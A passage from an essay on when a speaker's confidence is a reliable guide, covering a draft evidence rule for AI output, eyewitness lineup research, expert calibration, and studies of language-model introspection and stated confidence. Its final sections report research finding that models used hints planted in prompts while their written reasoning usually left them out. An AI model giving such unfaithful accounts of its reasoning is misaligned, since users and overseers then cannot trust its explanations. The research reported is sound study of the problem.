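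In May 2026, the committee settled on a redraft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and lists the requirements of Rule 702 in full. A party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The redraft also requires advance notice to the other side.

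The committee has made explanation the normal route and measured error rates the exception. PCAST put error rates first and would not accept any explanation of a subjective method without them. The two positions are closer when nobody can explain how a system works. In most such cases, according to the proposed official note, the judge should find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by calling an expert to describe how the system learned and to present validation studies with a low error rate. Under the note, judges should also consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to the case and whether the testers were independent of the developer, but they should give no weight to how confident the system's answer sounds.

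The committee decided not to send the redraft forward or publish it for further comment. It planned to hear from AI specialists and practising lawyers at its fall 2026 meeting and to reconsider whether the rule was needed at all. Rule 707 was still a draft in early October 2026. Furman had told the committee in May that a companion rule on deepfakes could not take effect before December 2028, even if they published it that summer. Any Rule 707 is probably at least as far away.

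### Belief without a measured error rate

Hair examiners made the main objection to the fourth view in their reply to PCAST. They admitted that nobody knew the error rate of comparing hairs under a microscope, but denied that this made their field any less scientific. PCAST answered that the missing error rate was "the central issue".

The examiners were right that an unmeasured error rate need not be high. For more than a century, police used fingerprints without a proper study of how often examiners were wrong. If examiners in 2010 were about as accurate as those in the FBI study, anybody who gave their matches no weight was ignoring strong evidence. But bite-mark examiners could have made the same defence, and their error rate turned out to be very high. A missing rate is therefore no evidence either way. PCAST overstated its case when it wrote that an examiner's claim of similarity has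 "no probative value" without estimates of accuracy, because an untested claim may have a great deal of value even though nobody can yet say how much.

Hair comparison shows how hard it is to guess how much weight an examiner's judgment deserves. In 2002, FBI researchers used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable, and 9 of the pairs, or 11%, came from different people. DNA did not contradict the other 89%, but the police usually had other reasons to suspect the people whose hair they sent in. If 85% of the hairs would have come from the suspect anyway, the examiners' judgment added very little.

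PCAST recognised that its standard is one for courts. It accepted that detectives may use exploratory methods to find a suspect, and that doctors may act on hunches with their patients' consent and for their benefit. A bad lead mostly wastes a detective's time, but it can cause a jury to convict an innocent person. Excluding untested methods from court also gives laboratories a reason to test them. Even in court, the standard applies only to experts, because Rule 702 doesn't cover other witnesses. An eyewitness may still tell a jury that she is certain.

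A hearer can believe a claim to any degree, whereas a judge must either admit testimony or exclude it. Suppose half the coins in the woman's box are genuine, and an untested adviser tells her that a particular coin is genuine. She thinks it equally likely that he is right 90% of the time and that he is only guessing, so she puts the probability that the coin is genuine at 70%. If it is worth £1,000 when genuine and nothing when forged, she should be willing to pay £600 for it. If she gave the adviser's claim no weight, she would stay at 50% and refuse to pay that much.

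A defender of the fourth view can fairly ask the person who arrived at 70% why she thought those two possibilities were equally likely. If she made that up, her 70% is another confident number that nobody has checked. But the buyer who stays at 50% is also relying on an unmeasured estimate, because he assumes the adviser is no better than a coin toss.

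## When human confidence predicts accuracy

The woman with the coins might know nothing about her adviser but a lot about other people who judged coins in similar conditions. If their confident verdicts were nearly always right, she could reasonably trust his confident verdicts without testing him, though PCAST would still have wanted evidence about him in particular. Eyewitnesses are the best test of whether good conditions can replace such evidence, because most people identify a criminal at most once in their lives and so never build a track record.

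### Why courts came to distrust confident witnesses

In *Neil v. Biggers* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed evidence that a rape victim had identified a man at a police station seven months after the attack. She said she had no doubt. The Court told judges to consider how well a witness had seen the criminal, how much attention she had paid, how accurately she had described him, how certain she was when she identified the suspect, and how much time had passed since the crime.

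In several studies from the 1970s, witnesses' confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy, at between 0 and 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. DNA testing later exposed hundreds of wrongful convictions. Mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to over 70% of them, and virtually all of those witnesses had been confident at trial. In 2005, Georgia's Supreme Court advised judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty.

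Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that the courts overreacted, partly because researchers had used the wrong statistic, the correlation between confidence and accuracy. Peter Juslin and colleagues showed in 1996 that this correlation can be low even when confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of all witnesses say they are 60% sure and half say 80%, and both groups are right exactly as often as they say. The correlation is only about 0.22, because the two groups differ so little. A juror instead needs to know how often witnesses this confident are right when they choose a suspect.

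### The five pristine conditions

Two psychologists agreed that a witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy when police follow five rules, conditions they called "pristine". Loftus and Greenspan (2017) report in *If I'm Certain, Is It True?* that the two had been adversaries before they wrote together.

Police should put only one suspect in each lineup. The others, usually at least five, should be fillers, people the police know to be innocent. A witness who guesses will then usually pick a filler and reveal her mistake. In the Duke University lacrosse case, police showed a woman a lineup of only team members, so she couldn't pick anyone they knew to be innocent.

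The suspect should not stand out in the lineup. If the witness described a thin man with a moustache, every filler should be thin and have a moustache. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for an assault committed by another man who looked strikingly like him. McAlister had become a suspect through a sketch of the attacker, so a likeness was to be expected. Wixted and Wells say that when a sketch leads to the suspect, the fillers should resemble the sketch too.

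An officer should warn the witness that the criminal may not be in the lineup. The warning may do little good if a detective has already told her, "We got the guy."

The officer running the lineup should not know who the suspect is. In a 2001 experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe, lineup administrators had instructions not to depart from a script. Witnesses still became much more confident if they picked the person the administrator believed was guilty. All the administrators thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none.

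Finally, the officer should ask the witness how sure she is as soon as she makes her choice, and record what she says.

*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) adds two conditions to the list. Police must have an independent reason to suspect the person, and they must test a witness's memory of that person only once, because a witness who sees the face again may recognise it from the first lineup.

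### Accuracy in the laboratory

Wixted and Wells averaged the results of 15 experiments in which adults saw a staged crime and then tried to pick out the culprit, who was usually in about half the lineups. Witnesses who chose the suspect with 90% to 100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time on average, and at least 94% of the time in every experiment. Those who chose the suspect with 20% confidence or less were right 63.7% of the time.

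The 97% is so high in large part because the police know that fillers are innocent and can discard any choice of one. There is no similar way to identify a coin adviser's mistakes. In one of these experiments, the most confident witnesses were right only about 85% of the time if choosing a filler also counted as a mistake. Suppose 100 very confident witnesses choose someone from fair six-person lineups. Eighty-five pick the culprit, and 15 pick somebody from a lineup that does not include him. Only about one in six of those 15, or 2.5 on average, will pick the innocent suspect, and the police can discard the other 12.5 choices. That leaves 87.5 choices of a suspect, of which 85, or 97%, are correct.

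The figure also depends on how often lineups contain the culprit. Using data from one experiment with fair lineups, Wixted and Wells calculated that if only 35% of lineups contained the culprit, very confident choices would still be about 90% accurate, but the accuracy of unsure choices would fall to 63%. In a national survey of American investigators, more than a third said they needed no evidence against someone before putting him in a lineup.

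### The Houston study

In 2013, the Houston Police Department's robbery division ran 348 photo lineups with witnesses to real crimes. Each lineup had a suspect and five fillers, and the officers did not know which photograph showed the suspect. Witnesses who chose someone rated their confidence as high, medium or low. The researchers could not count the correct choices, because nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty. Convictions would not have been an independent check, since a jury might have convicted a man because the witness picked him.

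Fillers are known to be innocent, so researchers can use how often witnesses pick them to estimate how often witnesses pick innocent suspects. In Wixted and Mickes's counts, highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 71 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers, so 17 filler choices suggest about 3 choices of innocent suspects. That would make 68 of the 71 suspect choices correct, or about 96%.

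This shortcut is too crude for the least confident witnesses, who picked 15 suspects and 54 fillers. Its estimate that about 11 of the 15 suspects were innocent is too high, because some of the 54 fillers came from lineups that contained the culprit and so had no innocent suspect to pick. To correct for this, the researchers had to estimate how many lineups contained the culprit.

The researchers used a model from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The model assumes that every photograph matches the witness's memory to some degree and that the culprit's usually matches best. The witness chooses the best match if it is good enough, and she is more confident when the match is better. The researchers fitted the model to the witnesses' choices. In the best fit, the culprit was in only 35% of the lineups, so 65% of the suspects were innocent.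 The estimated accuracy was about 97% for high-confidence choices and about 50% for low-confidence ones. *Confidence Counts* (Kiderra, 2015) reports that a second model with different assumptions gave similar results.

*Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* (Cohen, Starns and colleagues, 2020) tested the first model on 10,137 choices from 13 experiments, without giving it data on which lineups contained the culprit. The model estimated the proportion of guilty suspects well when lineups were fair but could be far off when they were not. The Houston team had checked 30 of its lineups for fairness by asking 49 people who knew only the suspect's description to pick him out. They picked him 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance.

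Wixted and Mickes later compared Houston with a laboratory study of 6,230 people that used similar lineups. When participants saw all the photographs at once and chose the suspect with at least 90% confidence, about 414 of 423 choices were right (98%). At 60% confidence or less, about 262 of 327 were right (80%). The Houston figure of 97% is still an estimate, but it agrees with results from experiments in which researchers knew who the culprit was.

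### How feedback inflates confidence

Jennifer Thompson hesitated over photographs for nearly five minutes before she picked out Ronald Cotton and said, "I think this is the guy." The police then gave her encouraging feedback, and by the 1985 trial she was sure he had raped her. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when she first picked him out.

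Experiments have reproduced this change. A 2014 review by Nancy Steblay and colleagues found that a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation, enough to make the average witness more confident than about 84% of those who didn't hear one. The experimenters asked witnesses how confident they *had been* when they made their choice, so the remark changed how they remembered their own doubt. In one study, witnesses who denied that the remark had influenced them were affected as much as those who admitted it.

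Feedback raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of correct ones, so it also reduces discrimination. Suppose 70% of witnesses have picked the culprit, and at first 60% of the correct witnesses and 5% of the mistaken ones say "I am sure". A witness who says this is right 97% of the time. If feedback raises those shares to 80% and 40% without changing anyone's choice, a witness who says it is right only 82% of the time.

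Praise can also lead witnesses to report that they had a better view of the criminal and paid closer attention to him. A judge who applies *Biggers* may therefore find three points in a witness's favour that all result from one remark by a detective. This is also a problem for the third view, because feedback can alter a witness's memory of how well she saw, and she can then sincerely offer "I saw him clearly" as her grounds.

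### When the conditions fail

Unfair lineups are the most obvious reason high confidence becomes less reliable. In one experiment that Wixted and Wells describe, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were right every time with fair lineups but only 80% of the time when the innocent suspect stood out. In another, the innocent suspect's photograph was a slightly altered picture of the culprit, and the accuracy of highly confident witnesses fell to about 70%. In a third study, the most confident witnesses were right only about 86% of the time even with fair lineups, and Wixted and Wells could not explain why.

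Poor viewing conditions seem to affect the accuracy of confident witnesses less than one would expect. Witnesses who saw the culprit for 5 seconds instead of 90, or who saw a weapon, made more mistakes overall. But fewer of them were highly confident, and those who were had about the same accuracy as highly confident witnesses with a better view. In one study, the same was true after delays of up to nine months. There may be a limit, because in an experiment that tested recognition without lineups, the accuracy of high-confidence answers fell to about 70% at the longest distances.

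Many American police forces did not meet the pristine conditions. In a late-2011 survey of 619 agencies that Loftus and Greenspan analysed, about 84% warned witnesses that the criminal might be absent and 69% allowed only one suspect per lineup, but only about 31% of photo lineups were run by an officer who did not know who the suspect was. So fewer than a third of photo lineups can have met all five conditions. Several states have since required double-blind lineups.

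A lineup that breaks a rule can still yield useful information, and Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) point out that Wixted and Wells never claimed that every departure from the rules ruins accuracy. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026) examined records from two American agencies of showups, in which police present one person with no fillers. Independent evidence was generally stronger against people whom witnesses had identified confidently. This supports the value of confidence, although police may also have looked harder for evidence against those people. The evidence was no stronger when confidence was high than when it was moderate.

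### The case against relying on a confident first identification

The sharpest criticism comes from Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) in *Convicting with confidence?* They agree that a witness's initial doubt is a warning sign, but they object to Wixted's claim, made to a New York jury in 2019, that her initial confidence matters more than anything else in the case.

Wixted and Wells supported their position by saying that witnesses in most of the DNA cases were unsure at first. They cited research by Brandon Garrett, who is one of the critics. Garrett obtained records of 161 trials, and in only 34 of them (21%) did witnesses testify that they had initially been uncertain. In others, the witness had first picked someone else or nobody, or said she never saw the criminal's face. Altogether, 57% of the trials had at least one of these problems. For the rest, nobody knows how confident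 the witnesses were at first, because police recorded the whole identification procedure in only four cases. The critics are right that the DNA cases can't show that confident first identifications are rarely wrong.

Berkowitz and colleagues also argue that something may influence a witness before the police show her a lineup. She might see an arrested man's photograph in a newspaper or on Facebook, decide that he is the attacker, and then confidently pick him from a fair lineup. The police may never learn that she had seen his picture.

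Their most important point for the wider dispute is that confidence predicts accuracy better for some people than for others. In research they cite, poor face recognisers were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. The 97% figure is an average over good and bad recognisers. A juror who knows only that the lineup was fair can reasonably use it, but she should lower her estimate if she learns that the witness often confuses faces.

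Even a correct average accuracy rate for confident identifications can mislead a juror, because most guilty defendants plead guilty and never go to trial. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 confident identifications, of which 200 are wrong. All 200 innocent people insist on a trial, while 97% of the 9,800 guilty people plead guilty, leaving 294 to be tried. Innocent people then make up 40% of the defendants at trial, although only 2% of the identifications were wrong. Under other plausible assumptions, confident identifications remain 96% accurate at trial, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

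### Experts who can learn from their mistakes

Experts make many judgments, so they can learn from the results in a way that eyewitnesses can't. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose hunches were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains cues that reliably predict outcomes and they have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback.

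Regular surroundings can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds are stable enough to learn. Someone who tries to pick winning shares gets plenty of feedback but has few reliable signs to learn from. The coin adviser and the forensic examiners probably have regular differences to learn but get little feedback. The port taster who reads the labels has both regular differences to learn and feedback.

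Kahneman and Klein warned that people can feel equally sure of skilled and unskilled intuitions, so listeners should ask how experts learned before giving their confidence any weight. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition explain how people become accurate, and accurate experts may still be poor at judging when they are wrong. To get better at that, they need feedback on their confidence as well as their judgments.

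American weather forecasters have given the public numerical chances of rain since the 1960s, and they soon find out whether it rained. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined thousands of such forecasts from Chicago in the 1970s and found them very well calibrated.

Political experts did much worse in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about 25% of the time. Many forecasts looked years ahead, which left the experts little chance to learn from the results.

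David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) studied 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, many about foreign politics. The analysts were well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident, so the subject alone does not explain why Tetlock's experts were overconfident. Someone who expected the same overconfidence from the analysts would have trusted them too little.

### The hard-easy effect

Good and bad forecasters may differ partly because their questions differ in difficulty. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Researchers call this the hard-easy effect and have also looked for it in language models. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error in people's confidence can make them look overconfident or underconfident even if they have no general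 tendency to be either, so the effect may not mean that people exaggerate their confidence on hard questions.

Suppose a man answers 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones, and gets 55% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones right. He tries to report 55% confidence on the hard questions and 95% on the easy ones, but he mistakes a quarter of each kind for the other.

| Questions | Times he says 95% | Times he says 55% | Average confidence | Share right |
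|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard | 25 | 75 | 65% | 55% |
| 100 easy | 75 | 25 | 85% | 95% |

He looks overconfident by 10 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 10 points on the easy ones. Yet over all 200 questions, his average confidence and his accuracy are both 75%, so he does not generally exaggerate.

His confidence still misleads anyone who takes it at face value. If he is equally accurate on the questions he misclassifies, he is right about 85% of the time when he says "95%". Someone who knows that a question is hard should give his answer only a 55% chance of being right, even if he says "95%".

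The choice of questions can also exaggerate overconfidence. Quiz setters like questions with surprising answers, which mislead people who reason sensibly from what they know. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991) instead asked which city was larger in randomly chosen pairs of German cities, and overconfidence almost disappeared. An error rate from trick questions would therefore make people's confidence in ordinary answers look less reliable than it is.

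### Conditions that someone has tested

A speaker's confidence can deserve weight without a personal track record if the conditions are good and researchers have measured how other people perform in them. A juror can give great weight to an untested witness's confident first choice from a fair lineup because thousands of other people have made similar choices in such lineups. Common sense is not enough to identify which conditions matter. In the experiments, a brief glimpse made little difference to the reliability of confident identifications, though most people would expect it to make them much less reliable. An officer who followed a script made a mistaken witness more confident, which people might not expect.

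The woman's adviser may work in good light with a magnifying glass and a reference collection. Until somebody tests advisers who work this way, these apparently good conditions justify only a little extra trust when he says "I know".

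## Whether speakers can tell how reliable they are

The woman could ask her adviser how often he is right when he says "I know." If nobody has tested his verdicts, he has no count to give her, so his answer is only as good as his judgment of his own reliability. He has some authority about his state of mind, and Fricker would let her take his word that he feels sure. But his reliability depends on how his verdicts about many coins compare with the facts, and he can't discover that by examining his feelings.

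Philosophers say that a person has privileged access to something about himself if he can learn it in a way that an outside observer with the same information can't. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger. People know when they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it. If advisers had privileged access to their mistakes, a hearer could learn something from their confidence that he couldn't learn from anyone else.

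### Answering "Am I sure?" by looking at the coin

Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people usually answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world. If you ask a man whether he believes there will be a third world war, he thinks about the same things as if you had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because he looks through the question about his mind to the question about the world.

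Alex Byrne turned the idea into a rule in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018): if p, believe that you believe that p. Although many things are true without your believing them, you can try to follow the rule only by first judging that p is true, and so believing it. Your conclusion about yourself is therefore correct even if p is false. An adviser who mistakes a forgery for a genuine coin, for example, will correctly conclude that he believes it is genuine.

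Byrne's rule works just as well for false beliefs as for true ones, so it can't help the adviser find his mistakes. The rule is about belief, not degrees of confidence, but the same problem arises if he answers "Am I sure?" by considering how strongly the coin's features suggest that it is genuine, because a good cast copy has those features too.

Asking a coin adviser whether he is sure can still be useful if it makes him look again. Suppose he has called 100 coins genuine, and 70 of them are. If the same features persuade him a second time, he will say he is sure about all 100, and the woman who asked will learn nothing. If he instead withdraws 15 of his 30 mistaken verdicts and keeps all the correct ones, 70 of the remaining 85, or 82%, will be right. That improvement comes from examining the coins again, which another adviser of equal skill could have done.

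### An impairment that hides itself

Sometimes whatever causes a mistake also stops a person from noticing it. In an example that Adam Elga introduced and David Christensen and others have discussed, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. She then realises that she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs people's reasoning, often without making them feel unwell. She can redo the calculation, but if she got it wrong the first time, she may get it wrong again for the same reason.

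When a pilot calculates whether she has enough fuel, her altitude is what philosophers call higher-order evidence. It bears on how well she has assessed her other evidence, not on how much fuel is in the tank. Suppose pilots do such calculations correctly 99% of the time when they have enough oxygen and 60% of the time when they don't. If half the pilots at her altitude are impaired by lack of oxygen and all of them feel sure, her answer has only about an 80% chance of being right.

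Christensen argues that a pilot who may be short of oxygen should become less confident in her calculation even if it was correct. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that someone who reasoned correctly may still know the answer, although holding on to conclusions in such circumstances is a bad policy. An air traffic controller doesn't have to settle this dispute. He can't tell whether the pilot reasoned correctly, so he should treat her answer like those of other pilots at that altitude. Hearing her say "I'm sure" doesn't help him, but knowing her altitude does if somebody has tested how pilots reason with too little oxygen.

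### The reasons people give for their judgments

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost all denied that it could have affected their choice.

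Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments with a plausible theory of what would cause them, rather than by observing what did. In other studies they described, outsiders who knew only the general situation gave much the same explanations as the participants, which suggests that the participants had no special access to the causes of their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson still thought people know better than observers what they feel, plan and pay attention to, so the shoppers could know which stockings they preferred without knowing why.

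Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that people judge their own memories indirectly too, relying on cues such as how familiar something seems or how easily it comes to mind rather than inspecting how strong the memory is. These cues often help but can leave out something important. Koriat, Robert Bjork and colleagues (2004) asked people learning word pairs to predict how many they would remember later. Those who expected a test after a long delay predicted about the same number as those who expected one soon. When each person made predictions for several delays, the predictions came close to actual rates of forgetting. People knew that memories fade, but they used that knowledge only when the question reminded them of it.

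The woman may therefore learn more by asking "How often do people with your training get this kind of coin wrong?" than "How sure are you?" The adviser can answer the first question using what he knows about other people's mistakes, though he may still think he is an exception.

### Two tests for introspection in language models

Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe how sure they are. A model can therefore produce a convincing "I'm not sure" whether or not anything inside it corresponds to doubt. But researchers can read and alter a model's internal states far more precisely than a person's, so they can test some of its reports directly.

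*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes two conditions for showing that a model introspects. Privileged access requires the model's report to depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second-order computation requires the model to represent something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess", and to base its report on that. A model also uses internal states to decide whether a film review is positive, so using them is not enough to show introspection. The paper describes a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule's reports could be very accurate even though it has no representation of its own states.

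A hearer who only wants to know what to believe should care more about privileged access than about second-order computation, because she would value an accurate warning that nobody else could give her, however it was produced. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) build this concern into their definition of introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They say a system introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could using the same amount of computation or less. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can then say correctly whether he has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

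Song and colleagues applied this standard to four GPT and Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" if they had been asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if they had been asked for a factual one. In a second test, they did no better than chance, and they judged themselves no more accurately than they judged one another.

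Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found stronger evidence of privileged access. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second, more capable model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples. The first model predicted its own behaviour in new situations better than the second did, and continued to predict itself well after the researchers changed its behaviour with further training. However, the researchers succeeded only on simple tasks. Singh and colleagues add that the model may simply work out what it would do. An adviser could likewise predict his verdict on an imaginary coin by imagining himself judging it, without learning whether the verdict would be right.

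The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It contrasts Binder's result with a study by Song and colleagues, in which models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also treats the question as unsettled.

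### Detecting an injected thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could notice a change he had made to their activations, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. He recorded a model's activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. He then told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the difference to its activations while it processed the question.

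With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed it to them. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and may have invented some of the details they added.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) found that training can affect whether a model's reports about its own internal states are informative. Before chat training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected concept in about 40% of trials with one and about 42% of trials without one. After chat training, it made no false claims in the standard test but missed most injections. When the researchers suppressed the model's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its rate of false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%.

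A model that detects only 10.8% of injections and raises no false alarms is right whenever it says "yes", but its "no" is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half the trials contain an injection, 47% of its "no" answers are wrong.

Singh and colleagues suspected that models in these experiments were detecting that something was odd, not that their activations had been altered. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had both done well on a version of Lindsey's test, but they often reported injections in these trials too. The models couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart even when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer.

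*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that partly answers this objection. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere. They kept the text the same, so it couldn't have told the models where the injection was. In trials with an injection, three models named the right place 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse with others. The Llama model also reported an injection in about 37% of trials that had none.

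A model that can notice an internal change may still be unable to control its internal states. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) reported that models could control their internal states, but the examples they gave the models showed what kind of text would succeed. Aoki and colleagues removed that clue. They made each model repeat one sentence 50 times, scored its activations after each repetition, and told it to maximise the score without saying what they were measuring. In one set of trials, the activations moved towards positive sentiment whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, negative sentiment or nothing. Other trials showed some statistically significant control, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

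Even if a model could reliably detect injected thoughts, that would not show that it can detect its own errors. If a model learned a false date for a coin from its training data, nobody has tampered with its activations when it repeats that date. The activations may look normal, so the model may have nothing unusual to notice.

### What a model's stated confidence measures

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Kumaran then showed each model its answer and asked it either to give that answer to a user or to say "I don't know". The models were not told about this second stage before they gave their ratings. The ratings were better at predicting whether a model would commit to its answer than whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

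This difference could arise even if the model's confidence is its best estimate of being correct. Suppose a man cancels his picnic whenever he thinks rain is more likely than not. His forecasts will predict his cancellations perfectly but the rain only imperfectly, even if they are his best estimates of the weather. Similarly, a model might commit whenever its estimate of being correct is high enough.

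Kumaran tested this explanation on the four models that answered without first writing out their reasoning. He used the probability each model had assigned to its chosen answer, which separated right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. After he removed what stated confidence shared with this probability, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness only about as well as guessing (median 0.49). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* similarly reports that stated confidence helps predict when models decline to answer, even after accounting for these probabilities.

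Kumaran's test depends on the probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence about its answer. This assumption is less plausible for the other four models, which reason in writing before answering, because their uncertainty is spread across many steps. In four of the seven comparisons he could make for these models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the probabilities did. Their confidence still predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, but the innocent explanation is harder to rule out for them.

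Kumaran accepts that stated confidence contains some information about correctness, but he thinks it mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. A model's "I know" is then rather like Austin's speaker giving his word. A user may learn from it that the model will stick to its answer, which is much less useful to her than learning that the answer is true.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that three small open models contained better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveyed. They trained a simple statistical tool called a probe to predict from a model's activations how often it would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.80. A second probe, trained to predict the model's stated confidence, relied on a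 different pattern of activations. The cosine similarity between the two patterns was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. The researchers improved calibration four- to sevenfold by adjusting the models' stated confidence to match the accuracy probe's predictions.

Miao and Ungar go too far in saying that such a model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to express it. They needed the correct answers to train the accuracy probe, and the model has no answer key. Two patterns at right angles can also give related readings if the activations they use tend to rise and fall together. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests a closer connection between internal uncertainty and stated confidence. In its tests, Llama 3 8B gave high confidence to correct answers and to many wrong ones, but further training moved wrong answers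 towards low confidence. The paper interprets stated confidence as a readout of uncertainty spread through the model, and says that training can improve this readout.

This would help developers, who can measure a model's errors and retrain it, but not a user who receives a confident wrong answer today, because she sees only what the model writes.

### Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

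Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user might take it as an explanation of how the model knows the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions and gave reasons that didn't mention its position, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had when explaining their choice of stockings.

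Researchers have since planted hints in prompts to see whether models acknowledge using them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models used the hints, but their written reasoning usually didn't mention them. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have written a sound argument, and a user can check its steps, but she can't conclude that those steps were all that influenced the answer.

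Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, showed that a model can learn to do a task before it can accurately describe how it does it. They trained Qwen 3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character had its own weights for price, noise and other features, which the model had to learn from example choices. Early in training, the model's choices closely matched the characters' preferences, with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions of those preferences matched its choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.25. With more training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe the preferences.

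The researchers then looked for an internal difference between accurate and inaccurate descriptions. They measured how similarly a model's components contributed when it made choices and when it described them. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models that described their choices accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. A developer might eventually use this method to check self-reports that nobody can verify directly. So far it has worked only in an artificial task, and ordinary users cannot access the components they would need to compare.

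### Believing a model about the world but not about itself

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues that people treat an AI model's answers as testimony when they argue with it, accept its corrections and rely on what it says about history or law, but dismiss its descriptions of its inner states as mere output. He thinks this resembles prejudice, because people reject these descriptions as a category without examining the evidence for them. He argues that they deserve the same kind of evaluation as other testimony, not that they are true. He also admits that training makes them hard to evaluate, since a model's claims or denials of consciousness are suspect if developers trained it to make them.

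The best reply is that a source can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. Nisbett and Wilson could believe the shoppers about which stockings they preferred and doubt their explanations without being inconsistent or unfair. A user can consult a history book to check what a model says about a battle. She has no comparable way to check its statement that it finds her question interesting, and it could have learned to write that from human conversations whether or not it was true. Petruzella accepts that the difference is real but thinks it is less decisive than it first appears.

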